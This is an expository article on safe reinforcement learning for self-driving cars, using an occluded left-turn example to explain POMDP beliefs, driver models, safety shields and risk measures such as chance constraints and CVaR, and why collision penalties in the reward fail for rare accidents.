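# Safe Reinforcement Learning for Driving When the Traffic State and Other Drivers' Behaviour Are Uncertain

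## Safe reinforcement learning for driving and what the car cannot know

Safe reinforcement learning for driving studies how a self-driving car can learn its behaviour by trial and error while meeting safety requirements, such as a minimum distance to every other car. A left turn across oncoming traffic shows why this is hard. The self-driving car, or ego vehicle, is waiting in the middle of a junction. An oncoming car travelling at 50 km/h is 60 metres, or a little over four seconds, from the point where the two paths cross. A truck parked on the far side blocks the view of part of the oncoming lane. Whether the ego vehicle can turn now with enough clearance depends on whether a motorcycle is coming up behind the truck, and on whether the driver in view intends to go straight, slow down to let it turn, or turn off early. Because the ego vehicle cannot observe either of these things, its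 clearance from the nearest vehicle is a random quantity, and the most we can require is that this clearance stay above some bound with high probability.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning treats driving as a sequence of decisions. At each step the ego vehicle is in a state s, which holds the positions, speeds and headings of the cars on the scene. It takes an action a, for instance to brake or to change lanes. The scene moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the car receives a number, the reward R(s, a), that rates how things are going. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, together with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, make up a Markov decision process. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the car got there.) The rule by which the car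 picks its actions is its policy, π. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the car can expect from there on:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

Learning consists in trying actions, mostly in simulation, and shifting the policy toward those that lead to higher value.

In Leurent's doctoral thesis (2020), *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Behavioural Planning in Autonomous Driving*, the car picks one of five actions every second: change lanes left, change lanes right, speed up, slow down, or make no change. The reward is simple: 1 for driving at full speed, 0 after a collision, and 0.5 otherwise. It is never negative, because a car facing a long run of negative rewards may do best by crashing early to end the episode.

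Leurent illustrates a flaw in putting safety into the reward with a car deciding whether to merge into a roundabout. A successful merge has a reward of 1 and waiting has a reward of 0. If one merge in 10,000 ends in an accident, the accident penalty must be 9,999 for merging and waiting to have the same average reward. With any smaller penalty, the car merges. With a penalty of 9,999, the reward for merging also has a variance of 9,999. Nearly all of that variance comes from accidents, which the learner rarely encounters, and this is likely to hamper learning.

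### Budgets and shields

The usual remedy is to take safety out of the reward and keep a separate account of it. In a constrained Markov decision process each step carries a cost C as well as a reward, and the task becomes

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ β,

where β is the budget. If the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and a collision ends the trip, then (leaving the discounting aside) the expected cost is simply the chance of a collision per trip. Nobody has to say how many successful merges a crash is worth. Somebody does still have to choose β, and Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn of trouble on both sides: a loose cost function may leave the car unprotected while it learns, and a budget of zero may leave it with a very poor reward.

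An expected cost is also an average, so a policy can drive recklessly at one junction in a hundred and stay within budget by being over-careful at the other ninety-nine. Some versions of the constraint therefore limit the probability of exceeding the budget, or apply at every step. The budget constrains only the final policy. As Leurent points out, changing the definition of the best policy does not prevent failures during learning.

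A shield deals with single steps directly by filtering out actions it classifies as unsafe before the policy chooses. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, apply such a filter to a planner that searches ahead instead of learning, but it would work the same way for a learned policy. At each step, the filter checks what would happen if the car ahead braked at its physical limit, 8 m/s², until it stopped. It removes any acceleration that would leave the ego vehicle unable to stop in time and any lane change that would lead to a crash. One braking action always remains available to the planner.

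The guarantee is strong, but it requires the position and speed of the car ahead and a limit on what that car can do. At the junction with the truck, the filter has no position or speed for anything that may be behind the truck. It could assume the worst behaviour that the visible car's brakes and engine allow, but then it might never permit the turn.

### Two kinds of ignorance

The ego vehicle has incomplete information about two things. The first is the traffic state, meaning the positions and speeds of other road users. Sensors are noisy, have limited range, and can be blocked by trucks, which is called occlusion. The second is the driver model, the rule by which another driver turns a situation into an action. It includes the driver's intended route and parameters, written θ, such as desired speed, preferred time gap, and willingness to yield. No sensor measures these. Leurent illustrates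 both kinds of uncertainty with drawings from a French publisher of driving-test books, in which a bend that hides the road is an "area of potential danger" and the space around a person of unknown intentions is an "area of uncertainty".

The two kinds of uncertainty call for different remedies. The ego vehicle can edge forward until it can see past the truck and check for the motorcycle, but this reveals little about whether the oncoming driver will give way. To learn that, it has to watch how the driver behaves.

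Observation can reduce only some of the uncertainty. Sunberg and Kochenderfer class a driver's disposition as reducible (epistemic) uncertainty, since a few seconds of observation narrow it down, and the small random variations in anyone's driving as irreducible (aleatoric). The distinction is not sharp, because dispositions change over time. In their overview of traffic models, *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008) describe drivers who keep time gaps up to 1.8 times their usual length after being in a jam, and who take about five minutes to adapt. The ego vehicle's estimate of a driver's disposition from before a jam may therefore be wrong afterwards.

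### Hidden states and beliefs

A Markov decision process assumes that the car sees the state. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops that assumption. The car receives an observation o instead, with a probability Z(o | s′, a) that depends on the new state and the action just taken. Since it cannot act on the state, it acts on a belief, a probability distribution b over the states the world might be in, given everything observed so far. Bayes' rule carries the belief from one step to the next:

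b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts where the world will have moved, and the factor in front favours the states that fit what the sensors then report. Suppose the ego vehicle starts with even odds that the oncoming driver is one who yields. Suppose also that yielding drivers ease off at this distance eight times in ten, and other drivers two times in ten. The car eases off. The probability of a yielding driver goes from 0.5 to 0.8. (How a car does this for a whole scene, in real time, is the subject of the next section but one.)

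In that example the unknown was a trait of the driver, yet the formula treated it as part of the state. This works in general. Sunberg and Kochenderfer write the state of a scene with N other cars as

s = (q₀, q₁, θ₁, …, q_N, θ_N),

where q₀ is the position and velocity of the ego vehicle, qᵢ the position and velocity of car i, and θᵢ the parameters of its driver. The observation contains the q's only. Each θᵢ stays fixed while the car's motion gives it away bit by bit. A vehicle behind the truck fits into the same scheme, as a q that is missing from the observation. So one formalism covers both kinds of ignorance.

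Leurent instead models the same problem with a fully visible state, and treats the destinations and driver parameters as unknown constants in the transition law P. This choice leads to different methods. A planner with hidden states keeps probabilities for each driver, while one with unknown constants can find a region of parameter values that contains the true ones with high confidence and plan for the worst case within it.

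The main advantage of a POMDP is that it accounts for the value of information. Edging forward at the junction earns no reward in itself, but it reduces the car's uncertainty and so leads to better decisions a second later, which an optimal POMDP policy takes into account. Finding that policy is computationally hard. With n possible states, a belief is a point in a continuous space of about n dimensions, and the exact problem is PSPACE-complete even over a finite horizon. An efficient general algorithm is therefore unlikely, and practical methods use approximations.

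### The simulated drivers

Many of the experiments in this field fill their roads with two driver models from traffic engineering. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) governs speed. It goes back to Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, who wanted to reproduce the traffic jams that detectors had recorded on German freeways. A car at speed v, with a gap g to the car ahead, accelerates at

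A · [ 1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (D/g)² ], with D = g₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(AB)).

On an empty road only the first two terms matter, and the car accelerates until it reaches its desired speed v₀. As the gap g shrinks toward the desired gap D, the last term dominates and the car brakes. D consists of a standstill distance g₀, the distance the car travels in the time gap T, and a part that grows with Δv, the rate at which the car is closing on the one ahead. A is the maximum acceleration and B a comfortable rate of braking. The second model, MOBIL ("minimizing overall braking induced by lane change"), governs lane changes and uses accelerations calculated with the first. A driver changes lanes if the new follower would not have to brake harder than a safe limit, and if the driver's own gain in acceleration, plus a politeness factor p times the gains or losses of the old and new followers, exceeds a threshold.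 The driver ignores the followers' gains and losses at p = 0 and counts them as much as their own at p = 1.

The values that Sunberg and Kochenderfer use, adapted from Kesting and colleagues, give an idea of what θ contains:

| Parameter | Timid | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed v₀ (m/s) | 27.8 | 33.3 | 38.9 |
| Time gap T (s) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Standstill distance g₀ (m) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
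| Maximum acceleration A (m/s²) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Comfortable braking B (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Politeness p | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Safe braking limit for the new follower (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Lane-change threshold (m/s²) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

At 25 m/s (90 km/h) behind a car moving at the same speed, the timid driver wants a gap of 54 metres and the aggressive driver wants 25 metres. A planner that mistakes one for the other will badly mispredict which gaps will open.

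Sunberg and Kochenderfer measured how much this matters. Their ego vehicle had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within 1,000 metres, with up to ten vehicles on the modelled stretch of road. They ran each planner 5,000 times at each of several weightings of safety against success. A planner that modelled every driver as normal often reached the lane but caused many unsafe events. A planner that treated the differences between drivers as new random noise at every step was safe but cautious, and never succeeded in more than 80% of runs. Compared with these two, a POMDP planner that carried its belief about the drivers from one step to the next typically either halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50%. Its advantage over simpler estimators depended on how drivers' traits were correlated. When a single "aggressiveness" number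 fixed all eight parameters, planning with the average estimate did nearly as well as planning with the drivers' true parameters, but when the parameters varied independently, using the full belief improved performance.

These results come from simulations in which the drivers follow IDM and MOBIL and the sensors make no errors. The simulated drivers also never crash, because IDM brakes harder than B whenever it must, and MOBIL inherits this property. With the ego vehicle's own actions filtered as well, no collision could occur in the experiment, so "unsafe" meant that some vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² or slowed below 15 m/s. Kesting and colleagues acknowledge that models of this kind assume rational drivers who avoid collisions. Simulating accidents would require modelling lapses in human perception and reaction, for which they knew of no general model.

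Neither model covers the left turn. IDM responds only to cars in its own lane, so Leurent had to add a rule for four-way crossings. Each simulated car projects its neighbours' motion three seconds ahead at constant velocity, and if this predicts a collision, road priority determines which car yields. A policy trained in that simulator therefore learns about yielding only from this rule.

### Where the field stands

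By 2025 reinforcement learning had been applied to most standard driving tasks, from lane keeping to roundabouts. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) credit CarPlanner with being the first reinforcement learning planner to beat the best imitation-based and rule-based planners on nuPlan, a large benchmark built from real driving data. Other systems in the survey train on raw sensor input, and one of them, RAD, does so inside photorealistic reconstructions of streets. Most studies train a single car and treat the other drivers as part of the environment. Safety is mostly handled through reward penalties for collisions, or for a short distance or time to collision, which is the approach that gave such a bad result in the roundabout calculation.

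The POMDP is now a common starting point. For example, *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a POMDP and trains a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will evolve, so that the policy can practise on predicted scenes. The world model represents the ego vehicle's dynamics separately from those of its surroundings, which helps when the car's mass or steering changes. It treats other drivers as part of the learned surroundings and has no separate parameters for them.

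In mid-2026, much of the research effort focused on scale. *CLEAR* (2026) applies large-scale reinforcement learning to end-to-end driving, in which a single system turns sensor input into driving decisions, and *TerraTransfer* (2026) uses no expert demonstrations. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) and *Pictura* (2026) use self-play, in which the surrounding cars are also learning. Self-play can generate any amount of traffic that reacts, which recorded data cannot. But the other drivers in self-play come from the same training, and adding more of them does not by itself enable the ego vehicle to predict what an unfamiliar driver in the oncoming lane will do.

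## How a safety constraint becomes a random variable

Suppose the ego vehicle at the junction needs 4 seconds to clear the crossing, ignoring the parked truck for now. Its sensors place the oncoming car 60 metres from the point where the paths cross, with a standard deviation of 3 metres, moving at 12 m/s (43 km/h). Based on drivers in general, the oncoming car will brake at 2 m/s² with probability 0.60, hold its speed with probability 0.35, and accelerate at 1.5 m/s² with probability 0.05. For safety, it must still be at least 5 metres short of the crossing point when the ego vehicle gets clear.

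A braking driver covers 12 · 4 − ½ · 2 · 4² = 32 metres in that time, which leaves a gap of 28 metres. A driver who holds speed covers 48 metres and leaves a gap of 12. One who accelerates covers 60 metres and leaves no gap. The measurement error of 3 metres adds further uncertainty to each gap.

### The margin and its lower bound

The safety margin is a function G(s, a, θ) of the traffic state s, the ego vehicle's action a and the other driver's parameters θ. In the example, s is the true distance of the oncoming car, θ is what its driver does with the pedals, and G is the final gap minus 5 metres, so the requirement reads G ≥ 0. A car that knew s and θ could work out G for each action and discard the actions with a negative result. The ego vehicle has only a belief about s and θ, and this makes G a random variable, with one distribution for each action. For turning now, the distribution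 of the gap is

P(gap ≤ x) = 0.60 · Φ((x − 28)/3) + 0.35 · Φ((x − 12)/3) + 0.05 · Φ(x/3),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It consists of three bell curves, one for each kind of driver, weighted by how likely each kind is.

A bell curve has no lowest value, so turning never satisfies G ≥ 0 with certainty. The ego vehicle can instead compute a lower bound L(a) that G stays above with probability at least 1 − δ, and permit only actions with L(a) ≥ 0. Below, the tolerance δ is 5%, which keeps the arithmetic easy to follow but would be far too lax on the road. A car that took a 5% risk at every crossing would more likely than not violate the requirement at least once in its first 14 crossings.

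*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) grades safety constraints by strength. Hard constraints hold at all times, probabilistic ones hold with a stated probability, and soft ones only encourage safety, through a penalty or a limit on expected cost. The paper's constraint functions include a noise term for the robot's dynamics, but it does not cover state estimation or multi-agent systems. A constraint for driving in traffic must also account for uncertainty about s and θ, which requires a way to reduce a distribution of constraint values to one number.

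### From the average to the worst case

The most lenient choice is the expected margin. The expected gap is 0.60 · 28 + 0.35 · 12 + 0.05 · 0 = 21 metres, more than the required 5, so the turn goes ahead. (Results in this section are gaps; the margin is 5 metres less.) But an average ignores spread, and here no driver would leave a gap near 21 metres. The expected gap does not bound the actual gap, which falls below it about 40% of the time. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to ride in a car that avoids crashing on average.

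A chance constraint, P(G < 0) ≤ δ, limits how often the requirement fails. This is the same as taking L to be the δ-quantile of G, the value that G falls below with probability δ. A driver who holds speed leaves less than 5 metres only if the true distance was over 7 metres shorter than measured, which has a probability of about 1%. A driver who accelerates leaves less than 5 metres in 95% of cases. Weighted by how likely each behaviour is, the total probability is 0.35 · 0.0098 + 0.05 · 0.952, or about 5.1%. The 5% quantile of the gap is about 4.8 metres, so the turn narrowly fails at δ = 0.05.

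The chance constraint ignores how bad a failure is, so a gap of 4.9 metres counts the same as a collision. Majumdar and Pavone illustrate this problem with two controllers, each with three possible costs that have probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The costs are 1, 2 and 3 for the first controller, and 1, 1.99 and ten billion for the second. At a tolerance of 30%, the quantile is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that compares quantiles chooses the second despite its 20% chance of a cost of ten billion. They accept that chance constraints suit yes-or-no events such as collisions, but the gap between cars varies continuously.

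Penalising the variance can still lead the robot to choose the worse controller. In another of their examples, two controllers are compared across four equally likely cases. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse in any case, but its mean plus variance is 3.75 against 3.44 for the second, so the robot chooses the second.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) deals with severity by averaging over the worst δ share of cases:

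CVaR_δ(G) = (1/δ) ∫₀^δ q_τ dτ,

where q_τ is the τ-quantile of G. In the crossing example, the average gap over the worst 5% of cases is about −0.1 metres, so in those cases the oncoming car typically reaches the crossing point just as the ego vehicle is leaving it. An average of values below a quantile cannot exceed that quantile, so any action that passes the CVaR test also passes the chance constraint at the same δ. At δ = 1, CVaR is the plain expectation, and as δ shrinks it approaches the worst case. It leaves out everything above the quantile, and within the tail a few collisions can still hide among many harmless shortfalls.

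CVaR is also easier to optimise. Gu and colleagues note that optimising a percentile is NP-hard in general. In *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) plan a car's path against sampled futures of the surrounding traffic. They note that a count of violations changes in whole-number steps, which leaves an optimiser no gradient to follow. They replace the count with the average shortfall in distance over the worst share of samples, and add this to the planner's cost function with a large fixed weight.

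Such an estimate can be coarse. With their settings of ten sampled futures and δ = 0.1, the "worst 10%" is a single sample. At the crossing, ten sampled futures would contain no accelerating driver about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and the planner would then detect no danger in turning.

The strictest choice uses no probabilities and requires G ≥ 0 for every s and θ in some set. Since normally distributed errors are unbounded, the designer has to choose where the set ends. With a limit of three standard deviations, the oncoming car may be only 51 metres away. If it accelerates, it ends up 9 metres past the crossing point while the ego vehicle is still there, so the worst-case G is −9 metres. An accelerating driver together with a distance error that large has a probability of about 1 in 15,000, but the constraint must hold for this combination just as it must for the most likely one.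 It gives no guarantee outside the set. The set may come from data, as a confidence region for θ or as an error radius from conformal prediction, and then it has its own probability of containing the true value.

Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose goal was never to crash would never leave the garage. A milder form of this problem occurs in traffic when no available action meets the constraint. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) therefore allows the CVaR limit to rise above zero by an explicit amount at each step. This amount records how much risk the controller has accepted.

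### Which unknown dominates

All four measures combine the sensor error and the driver's behaviour into one figure. Varying either the error or the behaviour while holding the other fixed shows how much each contributes.

| | As measured | Sensor error halved | Accelerating driver ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gap | 21 m | 21 m | 22.1 m |
| Chance of a gap under 5 m | 5.1% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
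| 5% quantile of the gap | 4.8 m | 5.7 m | 8.7 m |
| CVaR of the gap, worst 5% | −0.1 m | 0.0 m | 7.2 m |
| Worst case, three deviations | −9 m | −4.5 m | 3 m |

A sensor twice as good hardly changes the risk. Even a perfect sensor would leave it at 5%, because that is the probability that the other driver accelerates. Ruling out that possibility cuts the risk to less than a tenth of its original value. The middle column also shows how a small change in risk can reverse the outcome of a chance constraint. With the better sensor, the risk drops from just above 5% to just below it, the quantile moves past 5 metres, and the constraint permits the turn, even though the two cars still arrive at the crossing point together in one case in twenty. CVaR stays at zero, so a constraint on CVaR still forbids the turn.

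The variance splits in the same way. By the law of total variance,

Var(G) = E[Var(G | θ)] + Var(E[G | θ]),

where the first term is the spread that remains once the driver is known and the second is the spread between drivers. Here they are 9 and 79.8 square metres, so about 90% of the variance comes from not knowing the driver. The total corresponds to a standard deviation of 9.4 metres. A planner that fitted a single bell curve to this mean and variance would put the 5% quantile at 5.5 metres and make the turn. Meng and colleagues object to methods that assume such simple noise on the ground that it rarely fits real traffic.

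Whether more observation would help depends on the source of the uncertainty, which cannot be inferred from the figure of 5.1%. Suppose the three probabilities describe three types of driver, and the one in the oncoming car has already begun to brake, hold speed or accelerate. The uncertainty is then reducible, because after one second the car's speed will be 10, 12 or 13.5 m/s, and the ego vehicle can tell which. If the driver instead reacts only when the ego vehicle pulls out, and does so unpredictably, watching beforehand reveals nothing about the reaction. The uncertainty is then irreducible, and the ego vehicle needs a larger gap or a different action.

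Even in the first case, watching can make the ego vehicle miss its gap. If it waits one second and then turns, a braking driver still leaves 25 metres, but a driver who holds speed no longer leaves any. Waiting therefore replaces a 5.1% risk with a 40% chance of having to let the other car pass. A planner that receives only the total uncertainty cannot weigh these options, because the total does not show how much uncertainty a second of watching would remove.

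Recent driving systems do estimate the two parts separately. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains five networks to predict the distribution of future reward at an intersection without traffic lights. It measures reducible uncertainty by the disagreement between the networks' CVaR estimates, and irreducible uncertainty by the average spread within the tail of each network's predicted distribution. But it combines the two into one number before the safety filter uses them, so the filter can only become stricter or more relaxed in response.

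Which uncertainty counts as reducible also depends on the model. Sunberg and Kochenderfer treat uncertainty about a driver's disposition as reducible. In its driving test, *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) instead treats uncertainty from varied road layouts as reducible and uncertainty from traffic behaviour as irreducible, so a learner built on this view has no incentive to observe a particular driver more closely.

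The probabilities may also be wrong. If the share of accelerating drivers were anywhere between 2% and 8%, with the share of braking drivers adjusted to match, the risk at the crossing would be between roughly 2% and 8%. *DRCC-LPVMPC* (2026), an obstacle-avoidance controller, handles this by requiring the constraint to hold for every probability distribution in a chosen set. It rewrites this requirement in terms of CVaR so that a computer can solve it.

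The link to CVaR is an instance of a theorem, cited by Majumdar and Pavone, that any risk measure meeting four basic conditions equals the worst expected cost over some set of distributions. For CVaR at 5%, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than twenty times as likely as it was under the original distribution. An adversary choosing from this set can turn a 5% chance of an accelerating driver into a certainty, which is why the CVaR of the gap is so close to zero.

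A car that reassesses its risk at every step can also reject a plan now that it would accept a second later in every possible situation. Suppose it accepts a plan only if the margin, averaged over the worst two-thirds of outcomes, is at least zero. In one second it will be in one of two equally likely situations. The possible margins are −10, 10 and 20 metres in the first and −1, 1 and 2 metres in the second, with each margin equally likely within its situation. The worst two margins average zero in either situation, so the car would accept the plan then. Now, however, it must consider all six outcomes together, and the worst four are −10, −1, 1 and 2 metres, which average −2, so it rejects the plan.

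Majumdar and Pavone recommend assessing risk one step at a time, working backwards from the last step, so that each step's risk becomes the cost for the step before it. This removes the contradiction, but they concede that the result is harder to interpret than a CVaR over the whole trip.

### Why a penalty fails for rare accidents

A collision penalty inside the reward is at the lenient end of this scale, because the learner maximises expected reward. Leurent's roundabout calculation is an example of a general argument in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016).

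Let an ordinary trip have a total reward R between −1 and 1, and let an accident, with probability p, have a reward of −r. Accidents then contribute −pr to the expected reward. If r is much smaller than 1/p, this contribution is negligible beside what the car gains by overtaking more often, and the learner may settle on a reckless policy. So r must far exceed 1/p. But the mean of R² is at least pr², and the mean of R is at most pr + 1 − p in size, which gives

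Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)² ≈ pr².

If the probability of an accident on a trip is p = 10⁻⁹, a value they suggest, and the penalty is r = 10¹⁰, accidents lower the expected reward by 10, which is enough to matter. The variance is about 10¹¹, so the standard deviation is over 300,000, while an ordinary trip counts for at most 1. Estimating a single policy's mean reward to within 0.1 would take about ten trillion trips. The learner would drive a billion trips on average before its first accident. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, the standard way to reduce the variance of such estimates, does not help, because the baseline is then just as hard to estimate.

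Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles*, generalise the problem to deep learning on any rare, safety-critical event. Their 2022 draft contains a theorem about the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the network. If only a share ρ of the data is informative about safety, and the rest adds noise of similar size, the gradient estimated from all the data has at least 1/ρ times the variance of one estimated from the informative data alone. If ρ is one in a million, almost everything the network receives is noise. The assumption of similar noise is most plausible early in training, when the network's weights are random.

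Both results assume that accidents occur in training at their natural rate. A simulator can stage them more often, and Liu and Feng propose, as one remedy, training only on the critical events. Those events are hard to identify. Liu and Feng argue that crashes are not enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead take safety out of the learning. The learned part of their system outputs "desires", such as a target speed, a position in the lane, and which cars to give way to. A separate planner, which does not learn, turns these into a path that satisfies hard constraints, such as not coming close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time. This removes the variance problem from the learner, but the constraint is only as reliable as the prediction it uses. At the crossing, the most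 likely prediction is that the other driver brakes and leaves a gap of 28 metres, and a hard constraint on that prediction alone would permit the turn. To account for the possibility that the driver accelerates, the planner still needs a lower bound on a random margin.

The intersection experiment by Li and colleagues gives a penalty of 50 for a collision and a reward of 50 for arriving. Leaving aside the smaller rewards at each step, entering the intersection has a higher expected reward than standing still as long as the chance of a collision is under one half. Li and colleagues train their own policy on the average of the worst quarter of returns (CVaR), which lowers this break-even point to one in eight. Soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, ended 21.1% of its runs in a collision or another serious violation, compared with 4.5% for the better of their two versions. That version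 averaged 7.3 m/s, against 8.5 m/s for soft actor-critic. It also has a safety filter, so the reduction in violations cannot be attributed to CVaR alone. The variance argument concerns accident probabilities millions of times smaller than these, which are too low for an experiment of this size to measure.

### What test runs can show

A reported δ = 5% is a claim about how often the planner's margin will fail, which we can check by driving repeatedly and counting failures. If each run fails independently with probability p, then n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 3% and n = 100, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So 100 runs without a failure exclude failure rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. In general, n runs without a failure exclude rates above about 3/n at the same confidence. In 100 crossings, the 5.1% risk from the example would usually produce at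 least one failure, but the 0.4% risk would produce none about 70% of the time.

Testing a car against real-world crash rates takes far more driving. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites estimates that human drivers have one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States, and as many as one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. By the 3/n rule, a car would have to drive about 2.4 million km without a crash to show that it does at least as well as the US figure, and about 74,000 km for the San Francisco figure.

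In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) start from a human rate of one death per million hours of driving, or one per 30 million miles at 30 miles an hour. They expect society to demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines, or one death per 30 billion miles. Driving even these distances without a death would not firmly establish that a car meets the corresponding rate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car with accident probability p per trial has at least a 13% chance of completing 1/p trials without an accident, and close to 37% when p is small. Any change to the planning software means starting the count again.

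Simulation removes the limit on distance. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that GigaFlow, a system trained by self-play, accumulates 1.6 billion km in ten days. But the 3/n rule holds only if the test runs come from the same distribution as the driving they represent, and in a simulator someone has chosen the distribution of θ. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator that perfectly predicts one policy's accident rate may still fail for the next. If the new policy occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers but not simulated ones, the test will miss the resulting accidents. The closed-loop tests by Meng and colleagues are limited in a similar but simpler way, because the surrounding cars follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does.

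*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* measured the effect of changing the simulated drivers. Policies trained by self-play for up to 10¹¹ steps had low at-fault collision rates in traffic that drove as they did, and close to zero with a simple reward. The same policies failed to generalise to traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, and longer training did not fix this.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a related fault in policies trained on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu. The policies got through intersections without collisions in purpose-built scenarios, but when they fell short on outside benchmarks, one likely reason was that they relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. At the crossing, the equivalent would be a car that had rarely met a driver who accelerates. If such drivers made up 20% of real traffic instead of 5%, the risk of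 turning would be about 19%, however many times the car had turned without a collision among drivers who don't accelerate.

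## Estimating the hidden traffic state

We could calculate the risk at the crossing only because the ego vehicle already had a probability for each traffic state. In practice, it has to estimate these probabilities from its sensor readings and update them several times a second.

### Updating a belief

Suppose the lane behind the parked truck is empty, occupied by a motorcycle that the truck hides, or occupied by one in plain view. The ego vehicle's initial belief assigns these states probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%.

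It first predicts how the current belief, 70% empty and 30% hidden, will change over the next second. If a motorcycle enters an empty lane behind the truck with probability 0.1 in that time, and a hidden motorcycle rides into view with probability 0.5, the predicted belief is 63% empty (0.7 · 0.9), 22% hidden (0.7 · 0.1 + 0.3 · 0.5) and 15% in view (0.3 · 0.5).

Next it compares the prediction with the sensor reading, which shows no vehicle. Suppose the sensors miss a visible vehicle one time in ten and report a nonexistent one equally often. A clear reading then has probability 0.9 if the lane is empty or the motorcycle is hidden, and 0.1 if the motorcycle is in view. To reweight the prediction, it multiplies each predicted probability by the probability of a clear reading in that case, which gives 0.567, 0.198 and 0.015. Dividing these by their sum gives a new belief of 72.7% empty, 25.4%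 hidden and 1.9% in view.

The clear reading almost rules out a visible motorcycle, but it raises the probability of a hidden one from 22% to 25%, because a clear reading is equally likely whether the lane is empty or hides a motorcycle.

A real scene has too many possible states to list, so a particle filter keeps a collection of weighted guesses about the whole scene. It moves each guess forward with the driver model and multiplies its weight by the probability of the new reading given that guess. POMCPOW, the planner in Sunberg and Kochenderfer's freeway experiment, attaches such collections to the branches of its search tree and refines them as it searches.

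### A safety probability for every action

The ego vehicle also needs to know how safe each action would be in each state. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, compute this with a model checker, a program that calculates how likely a system is to meet a formal requirement. Their ego vehicle has to turn left at a junction without traffic lights and get 20 metres clear of it without a collision. P_S(s, a) is the probability that it succeeds if it takes action a in state s and drives as safely as possible from then on. The program gives goal states the value 1 and everything else 0, treats collisions as dead ends, and repeats the step

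P_S(s, a) ← Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max P_S(s′, a′)

until the numbers settle. The sum runs over the next states s′ and the maximum over the next actions a′.

The learned policy may then choose any action with P_S(s, a) above a threshold λ. Bouton and colleagues set λ to 0.9999, a tolerance δ of 0.01%. If no action qualifies, the car takes the one with the highest P_S. The same filter applies during training, so the learner can explore without needing to experience crashes first.

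The table of probabilities needs a grid of states. With steps of 2 metres and 2 m/s, the ego vehicle has 204 possible states, the other car 793 and a pedestrian 145. Together these make about 23 million combinations, and a second car would raise that to about 19 billion. For the scenario with a car and a pedestrian, Bouton and colleagues therefore computed one table for the car and another for the pedestrian, and permitted only the actions that both tables allowed. When the tables had no allowed action in common, the ego vehicle braked hard.

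They ran each policy 10,000 times in simulation. Each cell gives the collision rate and the average number of time steps to complete the turn:

| Policy | One pedestrian | One car | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.05%, 42 steps | 2.18%, 27 steps | 3.62%, 42 steps |
| Reinforcement learning with a collision penalty | 0.63%, 23 steps | 0.20%, 15 steps | 0.96%, 22 steps |
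| Random choice among allowed actions | 0%, 77 steps | 0%, 76 steps | 0%, 87 steps |
| Reinforcement learning among allowed actions | 0%, 17 steps | 0%, 22 steps | 0%, 28 steps |

Even random driving caused no collisions when filtered, so the safety comes from the filter, not from what the policy learned. When both a car and a pedestrian were present, the filtered learner took 28% longer than the unfiltered one.

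Bouton and colleagues also plotted collision rate against crossing time for different reward settings. Without the filter, they tried collision penalties from 1 to 5 and small penalties for each step. A collision penalty of 1.5 gave the safest policy that was no slower than choosing randomly among the allowed actions. At 5, the car never left its starting position. With the filter, the learner reached combinations of safety and speed that none of these reward settings produced without it.

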